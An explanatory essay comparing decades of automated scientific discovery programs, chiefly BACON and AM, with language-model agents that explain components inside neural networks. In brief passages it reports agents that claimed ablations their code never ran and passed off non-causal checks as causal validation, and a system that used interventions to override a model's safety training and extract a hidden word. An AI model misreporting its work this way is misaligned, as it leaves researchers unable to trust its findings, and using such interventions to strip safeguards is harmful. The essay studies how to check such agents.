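# What decades of machine scientific discovery teach about automated interpretability agents

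## What discovery programs and interpretability agents do

An automated interpretability agent is a language model with tools for running experiments on the inside of another neural network, the target model. The agent chooses its own experiments, then writes a sentence or two explaining what some part of the target model does, for example that it copies a person's name to the end of a sentence. Researchers want such explanations because a model's answers do not always show how it reached them, and they use agents because large models have far too many parts for people to inspect one by one.

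Since the 1960s, computer programs have generated and tested hypotheses in science and mathematics. These discovery programs worked on molecules, numbers, physical laws and yeast genes, and scientists have had decades to check the results. Interpretability agents go through much the same steps, so the programs' record can help people decide whether to believe an agent's explanation.

### The discovery loop

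Discovery programs and interpretability agents both work in a loop. The system receives data in some representation, meaning the units and notation in which it also builds its hypotheses. It proposes a hypothesis, tests it and scores it, then either revises it or reports it.

DENDRAL, a chemistry program from the 1960s, went through these steps in a simple form. Its data were mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. DENDRAL proposed molecular structures that fitted the rules of chemistry, roughly predicted the spectrum of each, compared that with the measured spectrum, and reported the best matches. Darden (1997), in *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery*, quotes one of its builders, Bruce Buchanan, on the change of aim behind such programs. Philosophers had looked for a method that produces true hypotheses, while Buchanan wanted efficient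 rules of thumb for "culling the reasonable candidates" from a set of possible ones, and such a search can only return something already in the set.

Darden describes scientific reasoning as a cycle of discovery, assessment and revision, and adds that the discovery methods can be weaker if the revision procedure is good. A poor first guess does little harm if the tests expose it, so much depends on the tests, and most early programs could not run their own. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) noted in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that most discovery programs were still not "closing the loop", meaning that they did not design or carry out experiments, or feed the results back into their models.

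Closing the loop in a neural network takes a copy of the model and some computing power, rather than the robots and time a laboratory needs. For this reason Tan, in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls this kind of research a "dream problem" for research agents. Tan also thinks that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running the experiments to reviewing and trusting them. In both settings, people still decide what to study. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the practice of science*, find that automation has mostly reached tasks with clear objectives, such as designing an experiment within a known range of options, while choosing the research question depends on interests and judgements that are hard to automate.

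### Discovery programs from DENDRAL to Eureqa

Meta-DENDRAL, DENDRAL's successor in the 1970s, analyzed known molecules and their spectra to infer general rules about how molecules break apart, which DENDRAL could then use. In the mid-1970s, AM (Automated Mathematician) started from elementary ideas about sets and built new concepts from them, including numbers and prime numbers. EURISKO followed in the late 1970s and applied the same approach to other tasks, including microchip design. BACON, which *Computational models of scientific discovery* (Kocabas, 1991) traces to 1978, searched tables of measurements for equations and reproduced several known laws of physics.

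Literature-based discovery began in 1986, when the information scientist Don Swanson connected findings from two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other and proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers. Later programs automated parts of that search. Adam, a robot scientist, proposed which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and tested its proposals by growing yeast. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* dates Adam's design to 2004 and its reported discoveries to 2009. That year, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University published the method behind Eureqa, a program that evolves equations by keeping those that fit the data best. It recovered laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums.

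### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. At each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at a single position. A component is any part of the model that gets its own explanation.

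A neuron is one unit in the middle of an MLP. It outputs a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings: a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

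At a given position in a text, an attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens with the most weight. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, is a much-studied example that researchers call a name mover. At the last word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it puts most of its weight on "Mary" and makes "Mary" more likely as the next token.

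A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the target model's activations by adding up a few directions from many thousands. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature in Google's Gemma-2 models that responds to informal French in messages about technical problems.

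The field turned to features because single neurons often fire on unrelated inputs, but whether it had to is now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one modern model have one main job. In reply, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) reported measurements on 23 models, which showed that larger models could do without a larger share of their neurons on each token but still needed a greater number of them.

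A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one behaviour. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses the circuit behind the Mary and John sentence as a test case, in a version with 18 heads. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Heads in the middle layers pass this information on, which keeps the name movers from attending to "John", and the name movers then copy the remaining name. Interpretability researchers call this behaviour indirect object identification (IOI).

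### The standard tools

The simplest tool records activations. A researcher runs thousands of passages through the model and lists those on which a neuron activates most strongly. If they all mention bridges, the neuron probably has something to do with bridges. For an attention head, the researcher records the attention pattern, which is the weight the head gives to each earlier token.

The logit lens turns a list of numbers from the middle of the model into words. It applies the model's own final steps too early, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

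*p* = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> · LN(*h*))

Here *h* is the list of numbers, LN is the model's last normalisation step, *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities *p*. When an agent applied the lens to the output of head 9.9, the name the head was attending to often had a probability above 0.9.

These readings show what correlates with a behaviour. To find out what causes it, researchers must intervene by changing a prompt, an activation or a weight and measuring how the output changes. In activation patching, they run two prompts and replace a component's output in one run with the same component's output from the other. Suppose a model completes "The capital city of Italy is" with "Rome", and a researcher patches in one head's output from the same sentence about Germany. If "Rome" becomes less likely, the head was helping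 to produce it, and if "Berlin" also becomes more likely, the head's output carries the identity of the country. If "Rome" becomes more likely, the head was making the right answer less likely. If nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret. Haklay and colleagues warn their agent that the head may have no influence, or that its output may hold the same relevant information in both runs.

Steering means strengthening or weakening an activation while the model generates text. In 2024 Anthropic raised the activation of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model Claude to an artificially high level, and the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. The podcast episode *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, from The Cognitive Revolution, uses the demonstration to give listeners an intuition for what features are.

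### From one-shot labels to agents

One-shot labelling gives a language model a fixed set of evidence about a component and asks once for a description. It dates to May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried it on GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a second language model receives a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activation on each and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, then predicted the activations from each explanation alone. An explanation scored higher the closer these predictions were to the actual activations.

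In OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the team released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the model. A little over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Even a good score meant only that the explanation matched when the neuron fires. The team gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the label would be the same. Later that year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the most confident of these labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They found high error rates and little sign that the neurons played the causal role that the labels implied.

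In the OpenAI project, scores went up when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. The team hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses "just as an interpretability researcher would". Haklay and colleagues credit MAIA, an agent that Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues presented in 2024, with showing that a system could design the experiments itself.

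The agent that Haklay and colleagues built is typical of current designs. A language model, Claude Opus 4.1, receives one component, 20 prompts and the reading and patching tools described above. In each round it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments, often with prompts it has written itself. It stops when it returns a final hypothesis. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

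Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, InterpAgent, does something similar for features. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not, runs them through the target model, and ranks the hypothesis on seven measures. This can improve on a one-shot label. For the informal-French feature, the one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, and missed the French. All four revised labels included the French and ranked higher.

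Overall, a revised label ranked first for 64 percent of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates do not establish that a typical revision improves on the first attempt, because up to four revisions competed with each original. With four revisions and five equally good labels, a revision would rank first 80 percent of the time by chance.

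Researchers have since applied agents to larger models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used them to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That is much higher than the poor scores of 2023, but the passages used for comparison were random text, which is easier to rule out than text similar to what makes the neuron fire.

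### An agent run from question to explanation

An imaginary run of an agent modelled on the one Haklay and colleagues built shows where an explanation can go wrong. Each weak point needs a check, and later sections discuss the checks in the order they come up here.

A researcher wants to know how a small language model completes "If today is Tuesday, tomorrow is" with "Wednesday". The researcher gives an agent one component, head 8.3, and 20 prompts of this form. This setup could already mislead the agent, because head 8.3 may share the job with other heads and every prompt asks about tomorrow.

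The agent starts by reading the head's attention and output. From the last word, the head puts 80 percent of its attention on "Tuesday". The logit lens shows "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "Thursday" near the top of the head's output, in no clear order. The lens can only print tokens from the vocabulary, so if the head writes something like "third day of the week" that no single token matches, the agent will see several day names and have to guess what the head wrote.

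The agent then proposes three hypotheses. The head might copy the name of the day, with later layers computing the next one. It might compute the next day itself. Or it might attend to the last capitalised word. All three are short English sentences that give one head one role, because the agent has to report in that form. Haklay and colleagues, for example, instruct their agent to end with a single unified hypothesis that covers the majority of the prompts. An agent reporting in this form would be unlikely to propose that the head does one thing for days and something else for other words.

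Next the agent patches in the head's output from "If today is Friday, tomorrow is". The probability of "Wednesday" drops from 0.70 to 0.25, and "Saturday" climbs to 0.40. The agent takes this as proof that the head works out the next day, but a head that only copied "Friday" would have the same effect if later layers worked out the next day. Prompts ending in "yesterday was" would distinguish the two explanations. With the same patch from Friday, copying should push the answer towards "Thursday", while working out the next day should push it towards "Saturday". The agent tries months instead, sees the same pattern, and grows more confident without having learned which explanation is right.

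The agent then writes its description, which is that head 8.3 computes the next item in an ordered series. To score the description, a second language model uses it to predict which of 24 new prompts will make the head attend strongly to a day or a month, and gets 22 right. The rival description, that the head copies days and months, would also have scored 22.

In its notes, the agent calls head 8.3 a "successor head". A 2023 paper described heads of that name, and the agent's language model may well have been trained on it. If so, the explanation could come more from that paper than from the experiments, though it might still be correct. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles from memory, although it never mentioned recognising the task while analysing it.

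The final report contains the description and a claim that an ablation, which means switching the head off, confirmed it. That claim needs checking against the code, because Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none, and others that presented non-causal checks as causal validation. Running the agent again on the same head is also worthwhile, because Haklay and colleagues saw substantial variation between runs of their own system. A second run might well report that head 8.3 copies the day.

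## What data and units the system was given

The first thing to check about an explanation is what people gave the system before it started. In the imaginary run, the researcher had already picked head 8.3 and written 20 prompts about tomorrow. BACON, an equation-finding program dating from 1978, shows how much such choices can affect what a system finds. Its builders published the tables they gave it, so critics could compare those tables with the data available to Kepler and other scientists.

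### How BACON reached Kepler's third law

BACON started from a table with one column for each measured quantity. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, list the three rules it used to relate two columns, X and Y:

- If X and Y rise together, compute the ratio X/Y.
- If X rises as Y falls, compute the product XY.
- If X is nearly constant, propose as a law that X always has this value.

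The program treats a computed column exactly like a measured one, so it can multiply or divide that column again. Repeating these simple rules lets it find laws with squares and cubes in them.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. The cube of the distance divided by the square of the period is the same for every planet. BACON.1, the first version of the program, received the D and P columns for three invented planets and computed the rest:

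| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P, which falls as D rises. It then multiplies D by D/P to get D²/P, which rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies D²/P by D/P to get D³/P². That column is constant, and the third rule turns it into a law.

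The result is this clean because the builders made it so. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, quotes their own statement that the data "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". (Heeffer's printed version of the table has errors in the D/P column, which the figures above correct.) Heeffer also points out that another formula fits the same three planets:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

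The fit of this rival formula is weak evidence for it, because it has three adjustable constants and a formula of this kind can pass through any three such points. Kepler's law fits them with only one constant. The table doesn't rule the rival out, but a fourth planet at D = 16 would, since Kepler's law gives a period of 64 there and the rival gives 69.

Later versions used data that looked more realistic. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) ran BACON.4 on a table of the six planets Kepler knew, which they describe as data that "might have been gathered by Kepler". With distances in multiples of Earth's distance from the Sun and periods in days, D³/P² is 7.500 millionths for five of the planets and 7.496 millionths for Earth. Real measurements would not give the same round number to four figures for five planets, so someone had probably calculated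 those rows from Kepler's third law.

BACON.3 received data closer to what an astronomer might have. Its distances were within about 0.3 percent of those Kepler used in 1618, and it allowed for small deviations when it looked for constants. It received each planet's changing angle instead of its period, and from the angles it found a slope, *s*, which matches the number of degrees the planet moves per day. D³*s*² is about 0.97 for five of the planets and 0.95 for Saturn, whose slope Heeffer prints to only two significant figures.

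Heeffer accepts these distances but objects to the angles, because no table of them appears in the book where Kepler announced the law. They are angles at the Sun between the planet and a fixed star, so nobody on Earth can measure them directly. To calculate them, an astronomer must already have decided that the planets go round the Sun and worked out where each one is, so much of the theory was already built into the units BACON.3 was given.

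Measurement error was a smaller problem. Kepler's 1618 distances, combined with modern periods, give values of D³/P² between 7.43 and 7.55 millionths, so a program that tolerated deviations of 1 percent would still have found the law. In *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, Miller and Banerjee rebuilt BACON to handle noise better, and their version beat PySR, a modern equation-finding program, on some small datasets.

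Choosing the two columns was the harder part. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) describes an experiment in which 14 people received the distances and periods as unlabelled numbers and looked for a law. Four found Kepler's, and a fifth came very close. Kepler had the necessary data for 17 years before he found the law in 1618. Modern school algebra gave the participants an advantage, but so did knowing which two columns to relate.

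Kepler also tried relating the distances to other things, including nested geometric solids and musical intervals. In 1599 he calculated the distances from musical ratios. He got 1.505 for Mars, close to the observed 1.520, but 4.745 for Jupiter, where the observed value was 5.246. A program that received only distances and musical ratios could not have found the third law, however good its rules were.

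### Ptolemy's refraction table

The sine law of refraction is a harder test, because historical data existed and would have misled the program. Light bends when it passes from air into water. If *i* is the angle at which it arrives and *r* the angle at which it continues, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface, then sin *i* / sin *r* is constant, at about 1.33.

BACON.4 had no rule for taking the sine of an angle, so its builders gave it a table of sines, and it needed only a division to rediscover this law. They wrote that BACON.5 reached the sine in a subtler way. Heeffer replies that BACON.5 received the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle, and their ratio is the sine.

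The BACON.4 table cannot have come from an experiment. As Heeffer reproduces it, three of the nine sines for the refracted ray are greater than 1, which is impossible. The ratio for water is 0.75, the value for light leaving water. At the steepest angle in the table, the surface would reflect all such light back into the water.

For centuries the main authority on refraction was a set of tables by Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer, from about AD 160. Heeffer fitted a curve to the table for air and water and found that a simple formula matches every row. If *k* is the angle of arrival divided by 10, then *r* = (33*k* − *k*²)/4. The last column shows what the sine law gives:

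| Angle of arrival | Ptolemy's *r* | (33*k* − *k*²)/4 | Sine law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 8.0° | 8.0° | 7.5° |
| 20° | 15.5° | 15.5° | 14.9° |
| 30° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 22.0° |
| 40° | 29.0° | 29.0° | 28.8° |
| 50° | 35.0° | 35.0° | 35.1° |
| 60° | 40.5° | 40.5° | 40.5° |
| 70° | 45.5° | 45.5° | 44.8° |
| 80° | 50.0° | 50.0° | 47.6° |

A program given Ptolemy's table would have chosen the wrong law if it could express that law. BACON.3 could not, because it looked for straight-line relations. But an early BACON.5 could fit polynomials, and BACON.6 searched whatever forms of law its user listed. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) gives *y* = *ax*² + *bx* + *c* as an example of such a form, and that form fits the table exactly.

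BACON's builders attributed historical mistakes of this kind to scientists accepting loose fits. They said BACON could imitate this by starting with a large error allowance and reducing it later. On Ptolemy's table, reducing the allowance would eliminate the sine law and keep the quadratic.

The table is regular because somebody had already smoothed it. From row to row, *r* grows by 7.5, then 7.0, then 6.5 degrees, and each step is half a degree smaller than the last. Subtracting neighbouring rows twice is enough to reveal this pattern. Heeffer traces it to a Babylonian practice of building astronomical tables from steadily shrinking steps. Kepler noticed the pattern in a later version of the table by Witelo, a thirteenth-century author, and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his measurements to make them orderly.

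Kepler did not find the sine law either, but Heeffer argues that he did the most important part of the work. Kepler drew the rays as lines in a geometric figure and proposed that the ratio of some pair of lines stays constant at every angle. He tried eleven ratios and rejected them all. The right pair was in his drawing, and Heeffer thinks Descartes, who published the law in 1637, most likely got it from that drawing. This is conjecture, since Descartes never named his sources.

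### The hindsight objection

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected more generally, from cases like these, that working out how to represent a situation is a central part of thinking, and that BACON is a flawed model of discovery because it starts after that work is done. In a passage that Harkness reproduces in *Salient Sentence Summary*, they pointed out that Kepler had many kinds of data and could have read them in many ways. They concluded that BACON's builders had unintentionally relied on hindsight, and that the program works only on "hand-picked, pre-structured data".

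The builders' first defence, which Langley and colleagues gave in 1984, was that they wanted methods sufficient to make such discoveries and did not aim to explain historical details. In 1988, Langley and Zytkow conceded that these programs "do not fare well as detailed historical models". The defence answers part of the objection, but the builders had sometimes claimed more. Heeffer quotes their 1987 book, which describes the historical data in three cases, including Kepler's law and the sine law, as "essentially the same data that were available to BACON".

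They also pointed to how general the rules were. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that one small set of rules found versions of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's laws, as well as Kepler's. Simon and colleagues acknowledged in 1981 that, until such a program made a substantial new discovery, people could say that its programmers had supplied the knowledge. They knew of no formal way to settle this, so they examined BACON and judged it reasonably free of assumptions tailored to particular results.

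That examination covered the program, but the strongest evidence of hindsight is in the tables. In each case, a person who knew the law chose the columns, even though the rules work in both physics and chemistry and so cannot have been written just for planets. Schaffer (1990) made the same complaint about BACON and its relatives in *A Proven Domain-Independent Scientific Function-Finding Algorithm*. He wrote that the evidence for them consisted of reports that a program had found the desired answer in "hand-selected and often artificial cases".

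Chalmers and colleagues had also criticised the analogy-making program of Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, who replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998) that building a representation and using it are separate processes, and that researchers can usefully study each alone. They added that their program's inputs usually contained irrelevant and misleading material, and that other programs had built some of those inputs for other purposes.

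Their reply suggests that a fairer test would give a discovery program data that nobody selected with the answer in mind. Langley reports that BACON.3 could identify and ignore irrelevant variables, which partly meets this standard, but the relevant ones still had to be in the table. BACON's successes therefore show that a few simple rules can find a law once someone has chosen the right quantities, which is useful but much less than discovering the law from scratch.

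### Prompts and circuits chosen beforehand

Interpretability agents also start from material that other people selected. An agent can write any prompt, whereas BACON.4 could request new measurements only at settings its user had listed. In practice, though, the agent may stay close to the examples it received. In the imaginary run, it went from days to months and never tried "yesterday".

Twenty prompts of one form don't show what a component does in other text. The Llama neuron that adds "John", for example, does so both for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel. An agent given 20 prompts about passwords could describe only the first use and still pass every test. To find such an omission, a researcher can run a few thousand ordinary passages through the model and check whether the description covers those on which the component is most active.

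It also helps to find where a description stops being true. FAHRENHEIT, Zytkow's successor to BACON, did this for physical laws. In a simulated experiment, it mixed 5 kilograms of mercury with 0.1 kilograms of water at 30°C and found a linear relation between the mercury's initial temperature and the final temperature. It then raised the mercury's initial temperature in growing steps until the relation failed, and located the limit by repeatedly halving the gap between the last temperature that fit and the first that didn't. It did the same while lowering the temperature. The relation held for initial mercury temperatures from −18°C to 142°C, at which the mixture would reach water's freezing and boiling points.

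A researcher can extend a prompt set in the same way. For head 8.3, they could replace "tomorrow" with "yesterday" or "in three days", then translate the sentence, then place it inside a long paragraph. If the description no longer holds after the first of these changes, it described the prompts more than the head.

Sometimes an agent is also given a circuit. When Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on the Mary and John sentence, they gave it a circuit of 18 heads. Researchers had already identified these among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so the hardest selection was done before the agent began. An agent that only explains the selected heads cannot discover that the list is incomplete. The original analysis of that sentence counted 26 heads, including eight backups that take over when researchers switch off the name movers.

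If a circuit is incomplete, switching off a head that seemed essential may barely change the answer, because a head outside the circuit takes over. A more direct test of completeness is to replace the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over many prompts. If the model then stops producing the right name, the circuit is missing a necessary part.

Researchers can also include a few heads from outside the circuit without telling the agent. If it gives those heads roles that sound as specific as the ones it gives the circuit's heads, its descriptions probably depend a good deal on the assumption that every head it receives matters.

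### Features from a sparse autoencoder

An agent that explains features inherits its units from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the target model's activations, *x*, as a sum:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction of length 1, and each *f* is the strength of its feature and is usually zero. In the standard design, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …), which favours using few features at once. Like the shrinking steps in Ptolemy's table, the penalty imposes an order that may not have been in the data.

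In feature splitting, a small autoencoder might have a single feature for days of the week, while a larger one trained on the same activations might have a separate feature for each day. Suppose an agent strengthens the larger autoencoder's Tuesday feature, finds no effect on sentences about Friday, and reports that the model handles each day separately. With the smaller autoencoder, it might have reported that the model treats all days alike. Each label could be accurate for its feature, but the claim about the model would depend on how many features the autoencoder had.

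A researcher can repeat the analysis with an autoencoder of another size, or with neurons, and keep the conclusions that still hold. This takes little extra work for the Gemma-2 models that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando studied, because Google has published autoencoders of several sizes for them. Where no second autoencoder exists, a researcher can at least look up the features whose directions are most similar to the one under study. If the nearest neighbours of a Tuesday feature are features for the other six days, the agent has probably described one part of something larger.

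Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the model represents the word "short" by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "begins with S" and one for the word itself. If the autoencoder has a feature for each direction, both at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. It could instead use a single "short" feature that points halfway between the two. That feature needs a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ, and the approximation is just as accurate. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the general "begins with S" feature does not activate on "short".

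An agent studying the general feature will usually start from the passages on which the feature fires. These all contain words beginning with S, so the agent describes the feature as "words beginning with S". The description fits the evidence perfectly because the evidence never includes the S words on which the feature fails to fire.

Testing new examples helps only if there are enough of them, and InterpAgent's 12 activating prompts may be too few. If a feature doesn't activate on 5 percent of words beginning with S, 12 randomly chosen S words will still all activate it 54 percent of the time.

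A better test uses the description to choose its examples. The researcher runs the feature on several hundred dictionary words that begin with S and lists those on which it does not fire. The researcher can then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's raw activations, to recognise the initial letter. If the probe succeeds on "short" and the feature does not fire, the model has the information and the autoencoder has put it in another feature. An agent with access only to the features could mistake this for a gap in the model's knowledge.

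### Attribution graphs and Circuit Oracle

An attribution graph is a map of how a model arrived at one particular answer. Its nodes are features that were active on the prompt, and its links show how strongly each one contributed to the next. To draw it, researchers build a substitute for the target model in which transcoders replace the MLPs. A transcoder is a network that learns to imitate what an MLP does to its input, using a small number of active features. The imitation is imperfect, so for each layer the researchers add an error term, *e*:

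MLP output = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*

With the error terms included, the substitute gives exactly the same answer as the target model on that prompt. This can make the graph look more complete than it is, because an error term is whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and has no description.

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) presented a system whose agents read such graphs. A user asks a question in plain English, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features (cues that only happen to go with the right answer). The agents follow links through the graph and report what they find. They can also steer transcoder features and observe the effects.

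An agent given only the graph inherits every choice that went into building it. Usually, one of those choices is to take the attention patterns from the original run as fixed. The graph can then show that a head copied "Mary" forward, but not why the head attended to "Mary" and ignored "John". That is most of what needs explaining in the Mary and John sentence, and the agent could give a fluent account that leaves it out.

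The size of the error terms is easy to check because the graph already contains them. Suppose named features account for 55 percent of the influence on the answer "Wednesday" and error terms account for the other 45 percent. An explanation built from the named features then covers little more than half of the influence, however convincing it sounds. An agent should report the error terms' share with its answer, and readers should ask for it if it is missing.

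The links can be wrong even when the error share is small, because the target model may work differently from its substitute. To test a link, the researcher weakens the feature in the target model and compares the effect with the one predicted from the graph. Repeating the test on similar prompts is also worthwhile, because each graph describes only one prompt.

Tan and colleagues tested their system on three tasks: finding spurious features in the circuits behind probes, getting models to reveal a word they had been trained to keep secret, and using interventions to override a model's safety training. On each task it did about as well as or better than specialised methods that do not use the graph.

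The results of the last two tasks can be checked without the graph, because the agent's guess at the secret word is either right or wrong and the target model either drops its safeguards or does not. Success on these tasks is weaker evidence that the agents understood how the model worked. An agent could guess the secret word from a few feature labels and get every link between those features wrong, so its account of how the model stored the word would still need testing on the target model.

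## How the notation shapes what is found

Many systems look for new hypotheses by making small changes to old ones, and the notation they use determines which changes are small. Douglas Lenat, who built the mathematics program AM and its successor EURISKO, came to believe that AM owed much of its success to the programming language used for its definitions.

### How AM worked

The program AM (Lenat, 1976) started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union, deletion and equality. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for things like its definition, examples and worth. Most slots were blank, and AM spent all its time choosing a slot and trying to fill it.

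About 250 rules of thumb guided this work (Lenat later put the number at 243). One dealt with predicates, which are tests that an object either passes or fails. If ten times as many objects failed a test as passed it, the rule was that a looser version might be more interesting.

The rules also proposed new tasks, which AM kept on an agenda. AM calculated each task's priority from the reasons given for doing it, and ran the task with the highest priority first. When Lenat made AM pick at random from the top 20 tasks instead, it still made its major discoveries, but they took about three times as much computing time.

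A concept's definition was a short program in Lisp, a language built around lists. The program took an object and returned true or false. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, gives the example of a set of sets, which in plain English looks like this:

- x is a set, and every element of x is a set.

To generalise it, AM could replace "set" with "list":

- x is a list, and every element of x is a list.

AM then treated the edited text as the definition of a new concept and searched for examples of it. In this case the text did define a concept, though the procedure did not guarantee this.

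### From lists to numbers

AM started with no concept of number. *Results* (1978), a task-by-task record of perhaps its best run, shows how it arrived at one. AM searched for pairs of equal structures and found very few, so it loosened the definition of equality.

A tiny edit to a definition can produce a different test. In a common Lisp definition, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of each list is equal too. Removing the condition on first elements gives a test that any two lists of the same length pass, and removing the condition on the rest gives one that any two lists with the same first element pass. AM produced both of these looser tests, along with some useless ones.

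It then applied an operation called CANONIZE to "same size" and "equal". CANONIZE takes a loose test, *p*₁, and a stricter one, *p*₂, and looks for a way of converting objects, *f*, such that:

*p*₁(*x*, *y*) is true exactly when *p*₂(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is true

In this case, *f* had to turn lists of the same size into lists that were equal. AM found that it could replace every element with the same symbol, T. The lists (A, B, C) and (7, 7, 9) both become (T, T, T), while (A, B) becomes (T, T). AM made the results a new concept, "bags of T's" (a bag is an unordered collection that can contain repeats), which Lenat renamed "Numbers".

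AM then reached arithmetic quickly, because it already had operations on bags and only had to restrict them to bags of T's. Joining two bags is addition (TT and TTT make TTTTT), and removing one bag from another is subtraction. AM reached multiplication by several routes, reversed it to get factors, and used those to define the prime numbers.

This path depended on the concepts AM started with. When Lenat deleted the concept of equality before a run, AM never rediscovered it and never reached numbers. It spent the run producing boring results about different kinds of lists and sets. Lenat later conceded that because bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic, AM's discovery of arithmetic had "little significance" as evidence about how discovery works.

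### Why CANONIZE worked only once

AM found its most important concept with CANONIZE, which it never used successfully again. Kenneth Haase, who rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO at MIT, investigated why. His *Discovery Systems* (1987) reports that CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple differences between lists, such as a different order or extra, missing or changed elements. A bag of T's has no order and its elements are all the same, so CANONIZE had almost no differences left to recognise.

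People can group numbers further. On a clock, for example, 3, 15 and 27 hours all leave the hour hand in the same place, and treating them as equal leads to a new kind of arithmetic. This grouping requires a step that takes numbers as input, but CANONIZE could only produce them.

Haase's other complaint was that AM never recorded the groups it had found. The number three is connected to all lists of three elements, but AM had only the object TTT and no record of the group that object stood for. Lenat supplied that connection himself when he chose the name "Numbers".

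### Why small edits gave good mathematics

Lenat returned to the question of AM's success in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), written with John Seely Brown. They asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. According to Haase's summary in *Discovery Systems* (1986), they answered that Lisp has mathematical roots, so small changes to simple Lisp functions tend to produce meaningful changes in the mathematics they define.

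In elementary mathematics, a small change to a Lisp definition often produced another meaningful definition, much as changing one digit of a number produces another number. Changing one letter of a word, by contrast, usually produces nonsense.

Lenat thought AM's success looked "much more like a fluke" given that it had been searching through short Lisp predicates all along. If useful concepts are short expressions in a language, a program will often come across them even if it knows little about the subject. This also explains why AM slowed down. As it built new concepts from earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a random edit to half a page of code rarely produces anything useful.

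Lenat first tried to fix AM by having it discover new rules of thumb the same way it discovered concepts. This failed repeatedly. Each rule had an IF part and a THEN part, many of them more than a page of Lisp, and edits to them usually produced rubbish.

EURISKO's notation divided those two parts into many smaller slots. For example, many rules finished by printing something, so Lenat created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing instructions there. As he added more slots, the average code in each one shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce useful rules again. EURISKO could also add slots itself, and on average it gained a new kind of slot for every seven rules it found.

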